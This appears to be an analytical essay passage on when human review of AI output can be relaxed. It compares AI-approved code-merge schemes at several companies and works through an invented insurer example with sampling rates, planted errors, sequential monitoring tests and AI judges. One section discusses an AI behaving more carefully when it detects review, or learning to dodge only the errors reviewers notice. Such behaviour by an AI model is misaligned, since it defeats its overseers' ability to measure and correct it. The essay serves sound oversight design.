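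Meta uses RADAR, which approves low-risk changes without waiting for a person. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a similar scheme at the web-hosting company Vercel. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes one at Rewind, which backs up business data. A revert in the table means that engineers undid a change after it merged.

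| | Meta | Vercel | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can skip human review | Changes with a low predicted risk in which an AI reviewer finds no sign of danger | Changes that an AI classifier labels low-risk, with under 100 files and no protected code | Changes that pass a group of AI reviewers and don't touch areas such as login or encryption |
| Share exempted | 60% of eligible changes | 58% of changes in one large codebase | About 40% of changes |
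| Reported errors | Reverts at a third, and incidents at a fiftieth, of the rate for other changes | No reverts in 671 changes | No reverts or incidents by the end of the first live week |
| Later checks | Human review after release for some changes written by people | Weekly tracking of reverts, rollbacks and classifier accuracy | Quarterly review, including a sample of the AI's comments |
| What restores human review | An incident or a poor record, for one type of AI-made change | During the trial, reverts above 5.1%, rollbacks above 7.2 a week or unhappy staff | An engineer's request; no published limit on errors |

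Meta's rule for its own coding agent is the closest of the three to a switching rule. The agent works from runbooks, each a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each runbook needs its own clean record over 60 days: no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. Normally, only changes among the 20% with the lowest predicted risk can skip human review. For approved runbooks with strong records, the limit rises to 50%, and the most trusted can merge up to 2,000 changes a day. A runbook that causes an incident loses its clean record, and Meta can block it permanently.

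Adams and colleagues don't publish the minimum number of changes or the acceptable revert rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much a clean record proves. As a clean record leads to less human review, it also accumulates less evidence, because reviewers can't reject changes they never see. The listed criteria don't restart the 60 days when Meta changes the AI model behind a runbook. By contrast, the software company Ona treats a new model as a material change to the review policy, which needs a senior manager's approval (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*).

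Meta's low error rates are also hard to interpret. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so those changes should cause fewer incidents than the rest no matter who reviews them. Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they give only overall error rates, not separate figures for before and after Meta relaxed the limit, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

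Vercel made a better comparison, between low-risk changes that skipped review and low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. Engineers reverted none of the 671 unreviewed changes and two of the 513 reviewed ones. Vercel puts the upper bound on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6%, below its safety threshold of 1%. The groups may still differ, since engineers could ask for review and probably did so for changes they were less sure about.

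Vercel also set its stopping limits before the trial began, which made it harder to explain away a bad result. But the limit for reverts was loose. It was three times the 1.7% baseline, or 5.1%, while only 0.39% of the reviewed low-risk changes were reverted. The limit was therefore about 13 times the normal rate for the kind of change Vercel was exempting. The scheme is now permanent, and Vercel hasn't said whether the limits still apply.

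The classifier is another possible weak point. It labels 92% of security changes high-risk, so about one in 12 could merge without human review unless a fixed rule stops it. It also labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of risk, even though it may have missed something. Human review was fallible too. The one rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the classifier had flagged and a person had approved.

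Rewind first ran its AI reviewers for a week without letting them approve anything, and required 90% agreement with human reviewers before going live. Agreement has since reached about 99%, but this is weak evidence because people could see the AI's verdict before giving their own. The clean first week after going live is also weak evidence. At about 40 changes a day, the AI would have approved roughly 80 that week, so the true share reverted could still be nearly 4%. Rewind's most useful safeguard may be its 90-day limit on instructions that tell the AI to stop reporting a certain kind of problem. These expire unless someone justifies them again.

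Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the software company's changes merge without a human reviewer. The company first ran a pilot of just over 100 changes, none of which were reverted. Any engineer can request a human review, but the company doesn't publish an error rate at which it would bring review back for everyone.

### Habit and policy compared

When approval loosens by habit, the user who gets interrupted by the requests decides what to stop reviewing. The only record of the agent's past work is that user's memory, and a single setting can exempt harmless and dangerous commands alike. Review resumes only if the user becomes worried enough to change the setting. When approval loosens by policy, the company decides, keeps a record that others can examine, and can exempt a change to a button's colour while still reviewing a change to the login system.

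But the policies were partly based on the habits. Before its trial, Vercel found that reviewers approved over half of all changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Ona spent two weeks looking for changes that reviewers had approved without adding anything, and based its policy on them. A review without comments may mean that the code was fine or that nobody read it. Later failures help to show which, as they do with airline maintenance checks. Vercel has revert data for this purpose. Stark reports large gains in speed but does not report revert rates.

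Without a trigger set in advance, review tends to return after visible harm, on terms managers choose at the time. In March 2026, Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" after outages at its online shop, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. The company told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Under ISO's rules, tightened inspection ends only after five good lots in a row, not after a set number of days.

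*Beyond Code Generation* raises a problem for all these policies. If one AI model writes a change and another approves it, there may be little independent evidence that the change is sound. Rewind requires a person to merge any change that an AI wrote, and Ona requires a person to merge every change. But after Ona's policy began, each engineer merged nearly three times as many changes, and engineers often merged their own work within minutes of the AI's approval. The merge shows who is responsible for the change, but it is weak evidence that a second person has read the code.

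## A switching rule for reviewing AI output

Neither Utah nor Meta has published enough figures for an outsider to calculate how well its scheme protects people. The following example includes all the figures needed, but they are invented. A large insurer sends customers 2,000 AI-drafted replies a day, and at first a person reviews each one before it goes out. At three minutes per reply, that takes 100 hours a day, or about 14 reviewers.

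### The rule

The insurer defines three classes of error. A critical error, such as telling a traveller with chest pain to wait for approval before going to hospital, could endanger someone's health or cause a ruinous loss. A major error misstates the cover, a sum of money or a deadline. A minor error is a fault of tone or layout that wouldn't change what the customer does.

The insurer sets review rates by the subject of the reply rather than by class of error, because nobody knows what errors a reply contains before reading it. Each subject has its own record and its own lowest review rate.

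| Group | Replies a day | Lowest review rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected: medical emergencies and refused claims | 100 | Every reply, always |
| Cover and payments | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Routine: address changes, copies of documents | 900 | 1 in 20 |

The last two groups follow these rules:

1. Reviewers start by reading every reply.
2. A group qualifies for review of a random one in four after at least five days of full review, provided the last 3,000 checks found no major or critical error. After another 3,000 clean checks at that rate, it qualifies for its lowest rate.
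3. The head of complaints, whose budget doesn't pay for the reviewers, approves each reduction in writing and can refuse it.
4. Full review resumes at once, without anyone's approval, if a reviewer finds a major or critical error, if a complaint reveals one, if reviewers catch fewer than 60 of the last 100 errors planted to test them, or if the AI system or its use changes. A critical error restores full review in both groups.
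5. After an error, staff search the unreviewed replies for others like it.

The fifth rule is possible because the insurer keeps a copy of every reply.

The length of the clean run depends on the error rate the insurer can accept and on d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If d is 0.7, a run of 3,000 clean checks gives an upper bound of 3 / (0.7 × 3,000), or about one major error in 700 replies. If the insurer could accept one in 100, about 430 clean checks would be enough. Without the five-day minimum, the cover and payments group could leave full review after three days.

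In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) chooses the acceptable error rate by calculating when checking takes more time than it saves. In one example, checking a draft takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and dealing with an error that gets through takes 600. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Reviewers need 352 clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that, or about 500 if they catch only 70% of errors.

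In Lijo's model, a worker should stop checking altogether once the error rate is below the break-even point. But a worker who has stopped checking wouldn't notice if the rate rose later, so the insurer needs a minimum review rate above zero.

### A month of replies about cover and payments

| Days | Review rate | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Every reply | 5,000 | Major error on day 2, then 3,000 clean checks on days 3 to 5 |
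| 6–17 | 1 in 4 | 3,000 | No errors found |
| 18–22 | 1 in 10 | 500 | Major error late on day 22 |
| 23–27 | Every reply | 5,000 | No errors found |
| 28–30 | 1 in 4 | 750 | No errors found |

The error on day 22 was an outdated figure for the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays. The insurer had raised the excess on new travel policies from $100 to $150 on day 20, but nobody had updated the AI's reference documents. Staff searched the replies sent since the increase, found 11 more with the old figure, and wrote to those customers. The error occurred without any change to the AI system, so the insurer now also restarts the record when its products change.

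Reviewers read 14,250 of the month's 30,000 replies in this group, or 48%. Without the error on day 22, they would have read 31%. Once both groups reach their lowest rates, reviewers read 245 of the service's 2,000 daily replies, which takes about two people.

The insurer also needs enough reviewers to return to full review. On day 23, this group alone needed about seven. If the insurer had already dismissed them, it would have had to delay replies or ignore its own rule. It could instead train claims staff to review and give them other work when fewer reviews are needed.

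The next table shows how the rule would perform over many months for different true rates of major errors. It assumes a d of 0.7 and ignores the five-day minimum and the searches.

| True rate of major errors | Chance that 3,000 checks are clean | Share reviewed in the long run | Wrong replies sent per month | Wrong replies sent with permanent full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 81% | 14% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
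| 0.05% | 35% | 36% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 69% | 16 | 9 |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 96% | 20 | 18 |
| 0.5% | under 0.01% | nearly 100% | 45 | 45 |

At these error rates, relaxing review adds at most about seven wrong replies a month. At an error rate of 0.5%, the group has almost no chance of qualifying for less review, and 45 wrong replies still go out because reviewers miss three errors in ten. At that rate, the insurer would do better to improve the AI or the reviewers' work than to argue about how much to review.

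### How many errors get out before the first catch

If reviewers read a random share f of replies and catch a share d of the errors in them, they catch each wrong reply with probability f × d. The average number of wrong replies up to and including the first one caught is therefore

1 / (f × d)

With f at 0.1 and d at 0.7, this is about 14 errors, 13 of which reach customers. As with the light switches in continuous sampling, the error rate isn't in the formula and affects only how soon the first error is caught. The table assumes 1,000 replies a day.

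| Share of replies that are wrong | Wrong replies a day | Average wait for the first catch | Wrong replies by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7 hours | 14 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 days | 14 |
| 0.05% | 1 every two days | 4 weeks | 14 |

Fourteen is an average, and there is about a one-in-ten chance that the number exceeds 31.

The formula also gives the lowest safe review rate. If the insurer can tolerate an average of K wrong replies by the time a reviewer first catches one, then f must be at least 1 / (K × d). Suppose a wrong statement of cover costs $200 to put right, and the insurer accepts an average loss of $3,000 before it notices a problem. Then K is 15 and f must be at least 9.5%, which the insurer rounds up to one in ten. An error in a routine reply costs about $50, so K is 60 and f could be as low as 2.4%. The insurer chooses one in 20 anyway, because 2.4% would give it only about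 22 checks a day.

If even one error is too many, no value of f is high enough. With K at 1 and d at 0.7, f would have to be 143%. Even under full review, a reviewer sees an average of 1.4 wrong replies by the time they catch one, so sampling can't be used for the protected group. Adding a second reviewer would reduce the average to 1.1 if the two reviewers missed errors independently.

The insurer should measure d separately for each class of error. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people rated 23 kinds of failure by AI agents and expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates. But if reviewers caught only 30% of wrong statements of cover, the insurer would have to read 22% of replies instead of 9.5% to keep the same limit of 15.

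### How well reviewers catch rare errors

Research on visual search gives some support for a d of 0.7. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same effect in breast screening, where readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they had found at 50%.

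*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies reported larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

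*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, suggests a different explanation. If reviewers' minds are wandering, shorter shifts should help. If they instead require too much evidence before flagging a problem, the insurer could tell them to flag anything doubtful. It could try both cheaply.

Reading text is a different task from searching an image, and in studies of AI review, people often catch fewer than 70% of errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across programming tasks, and advanced programmers did much better than beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the insurer's reviewers also caught only 39% of errors and checked one reply in ten, there would be about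 25 wrong replies by the time they caught the first. A record of 3,000 clean checks would then show only that no more than about one reply in 400 was wrong.

The same experiment suggests that extra care after a failure doesn't last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and defects were common in this study, appearing in two of every three tasks. The insurer also can't rely on reviewers to know when they have been careless. In 34 of 43 tasks with a missed defect, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

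An AI's good record can also make its errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's answers to hard questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

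Lijo found a similar effect in an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Lijo tested only one AI model, but the result is a reason not to tell reviewers, human or AI, how long the current clean run is.

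The insurer should count an error as caught only if the reviewer stops or corrects the reply, because a reviewer can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts noticed 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a wrong AI rating (21%) than after a correct one (17%).

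### Planting errors to measure detection

The insurer can measure d by adding replies with known errors to the review queue, since ordinary reviews don't reveal it. Airports already use a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags to test screeners and give them feedback.

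Planted errors may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Each student did one ordinary block of 250 searches, with a T in 10% of them, and one block with an extra 50 searches with feedback. For about half the students, every extra search contained a T and came at a random point. The others got the extra searches as a single group, with a T in half of them. Both versions raised the share of real targets that students found, without a significant rise in false alarms. Students also searched longer before answering that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

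These results seem to conflict with those of Caruso and colleagues, who found that feedback after every item made people more likely to miss rare targets. The likely explanation is that feedback after every item shows people how rare targets are, while planted targets make targets seem more common. The insurer should therefore tell reviewers immediately when they catch or miss a planted error, but not confirm every clean reply.

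Planted errors have to resemble real ones. In a second experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for two different letters, and the planted searches helped them more with the letter that appeared in those searches more often. If the insurer plants only wrong sums, reviewers may get better at finding those without getting better at noticing a missing exclusion. The measured d would then be too high for the errors that matter most.

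The insurer plants one error for every 20 real replies in the queue, so at 100 checks a day it takes 20 days to plant 100. If reviewers catch 70 of them, the true d is probably between 0.60 and 0.79. The rule's trigger of fewer than 60 catches would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time if d were 0.7, and would detect a fall to 0.5 about 97% of the time. The software must block the planted replies so that customers never get them. It should also record each reviewer's results, because Becker and colleagues note that a run of misses can show when someone needs a break.

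Rest may not be enough to keep d high for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. They recommend rotating reviewers and maintaining the reviewers' knowledge of the work. The insurer's reviewers could spend one day a week writing replies without the AI.

### Changes that restart the record

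*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change after an AI system's deployment, including the users, their questions, the documents the system uses and the model. Under the insurer's fourth rule, any such change resets the count of clean checks to zero.

Restarts add a lot of reviewing if the system changes often. The table shows the share of cover and payment replies that reviewers would have to read if there were no errors.

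| Time between changes | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% |
| 2 weeks | 52% |
| 30 days | 31% |
| 90 days | 17% |

The insurer can save most of this effort by releasing small changes together once a quarter. It can also try a new model on recent questions while the old one still answers customers, so reviewers find common faults before the switch. If only one reference document changes, the head of complaints can limit the restart to replies that use it, and should record why.

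Some developers would prefer to release a new version without a fresh human review if it does well in offline tests. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines this idea with simulations. A developer can set a trigger for going back to the old version, based on how a sample of real outcomes compares with what the tests predicted. In one simulation, the trigger raised a false alarm in 2.5% of runs, within its 5% limit. In another, the link between test scores and real outcomes broke, and a monitor that relied on data from live comparison tests detected this in only 1.7% of runs. Offline tests can help the insurer reject a bad version early, but the insurer still needs to review real replies from one that passes.

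### Errors that cluster

AI errors often come in groups with a common cause. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found a set of 510 answers in which the model's average confidence was 92% but only about 1% were correct. All of the long answers sampled had hit the length limit before the model finished. An overall record could look acceptable even if nearly every answer of one kind was wrong.

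The insurer has the same problem with rare subjects. Suppose four customers a day ask about cover for musical instruments. If reviewers read one in four replies, they would read about 12 on this subject in 12 days. Even if all 12 looked correct, up to 32% of such replies could still be wrong. The insurer can fix this by dividing each group by subject and sampling each part separately. It could review every reply on a rare subject until it had 100 clean checks, which would lower the upper bound on the error rate from 32% to about 4%.

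Reviewing only the replies that look risky saves time but can miss many major errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this approach on translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of AI models found major errors in 28% of the 500 passages with the highest predicted risk. But reviewing the riskiest 20% of all passages would have found only an estimated 40% of the major errors, and reviewing the riskiest 40% would have found 63%.

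*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If an AI flagged every error it could detect and staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions would meet their target for reducing payment errors. That number would rise to 27 if staff also did ordinary reviews, which could find kinds of error that the AI couldn't.

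The insurer can still review a larger share of the risky replies, provided every reply has some chance of review and the insurer corrects for the unequal chances. Suppose reviewers read half of the replies about complicated claims and one in 20 of the others. To estimate the total number of errors, the insurer counts each error found in the first group as two and each error found in the second as 20.

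Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, use a more refined version of this method. AI judges rate every item, and people rate more of the items whose human rating is hard to predict. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human ratings to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. An interval that wide is useful for measuring preferences but far too wide for errors that affect one reply in 1,000. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also describes a method in which an AI rates everything and people rate a planned sample, and gives a formula for the number of human ratings needed.

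### Keeping the selection hidden from the AI

A record is also worthless if the AI writes more carefully when it can tell that someone will check the reply. It could do so without intending to deceive. If the instructions for reviewed replies contained the words "for human approval", the model could respond to those words by writing more cautiously.

The insurer should therefore choose the replies for review at random after the AI has finished drafting, and use the same instructions for all of them. It should also be careful about training the AI on reviewers' corrections, because the AI could learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and keep making those they miss. In that case, d would fall while the record improved. The insurer could help to reveal this by planting new kinds of error, based on complaints and on slow, expert checks of a few replies.

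### Testing an AI judge against people

An AI judge could read all 2,000 replies cheaply, but it may miss the errors the drafting model makes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement, because more of its rejections led to a useful correction.

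Using several different models helps, but they may all miss some of the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a reply that correctly describes the cover but leaves out an exclusion. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught many errors by flagging almost everything.

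Before relying on a judge, the insurer should compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same random replies, including replies the judge passed. Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. If one reply in 200 is wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time. A better measure is the share of human-confirmed errors that the judge also flagged.

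The human verdicts also need to be accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared verdicts from human and AI reviewers with those of subject experts. A majority vote of three trained reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. The best individual AI models scored slightly below a single reviewer. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an AI judge's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions closely matched physicians', but warned that errors can be correlated when one AI evaluates another. The insurer can use a judge to choose extra replies for human review, but should keep the random human sample the same size.

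### Tests that allow daily monitoring

A few minor errors are acceptable, so the insurer wants full review only when the error rate has risen. If it runs an ordinary 5% significance test every day, it will eventually get a false alarm, because each test is another chance for an unlucky result. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this on streams of AI evaluations where nothing had changed. A standard test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous monitoring did so on about 3%.

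Such a test keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. Suppose the insurer accepts minor errors in 2% of replies and wants to detect a rise to 4%. It multiplies the total by 0.04 / 0.02, or 2, for each reply with an error, and by 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98, for each clean reply. At a true error rate of 2%, these factors average 1, so the expected total stays at 1. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains the threshold. If the insurer wants at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, it raises the alarm only when the total reaches 1 / 0.05, or 20. The 5% limit holds however often the insurer checks the total and whenever it decides to stop.

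If reviewers report a rate of 4% from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 400 checks on average, or about four days at 100 checks a day. At 10%, it comes after about 65 checks.

The simple version detects a decline much too slowly when a system has a good record. After 3,000 checks with 1% minor errors, the total is so close to zero that a rise to 4% would take about 5,500 more checks to detect. Starting a new test every day and sharing the 5% allowance among the tests fixes this. A test that starts on day 30 gets a small share, so it needs much stronger evidence, but it would still detect the rise in about 1,300 checks. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* uses this kind of combined test for its trigger. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same theory to audits in which the examiner chooses each test based on earlier results.

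These methods control false alarms, but they can't detect errors that reviewers miss. If 5% of outputs contain errors that reviewers can't see, the total still falls towards zero. For major errors, the insurer's rule is simpler and faster, because catching just one restores full review.

### Rare catastrophic errors

Critics of sampling can rightly object that no practical sample will rule out a rare catastrophe, so a clean record can never justify relaxing review where one error is intolerable. Suppose one reply in a million would lead to someone's death. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher, reviewers who caught 70% of such errors would need about 4.3 million clean checks. That would take nearly six years if they read every reply, or 48 years at 245 checks a day, and the system would change many times before then.

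Even under full review, reviewers who miss 30% of errors will miss some fatal ones, and a person who has read thousands of safe replies is poorly prepared to spot a dangerous one. The insurer can reduce the danger by taking the decision away from the AI. For medical emergencies, the insurer could send a fixed text, written by doctors, that tells the customer to call an ambulance first. After the Richmond fire, the Chemical Safety Board similarly preferred better steel to more inspection.

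Another answer is to search for catastrophic errors instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. An error that affects one reply in a million overall might affect one in ten when a customer mentions a heart condition and writes in Portuguese. Fifty test messages of that kind would almost certainly produce the error, though a reviewer might still miss it. But testers have to think of the right combination, and their results don't show how often it occurs in real use.

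The insurer can also record less serious errors of the same kind, such as a reply that put the ambulance number at the bottom when the customer was only asking for a friend. Paperwork faults helped to predict pests in imported fruit, and these lesser errors may help to predict critical ones. But the protected group works only if the software puts the right replies in it. A customer may mention chest pain in the last line of a message about a change of address, and the reply will then go out from the routine group, where reviewers read one in 20. The insurer should screen every incoming message for signs of danger, and treat any emergency that a reviewer finds in the wrong group as a critical error, even if the reply was correct.
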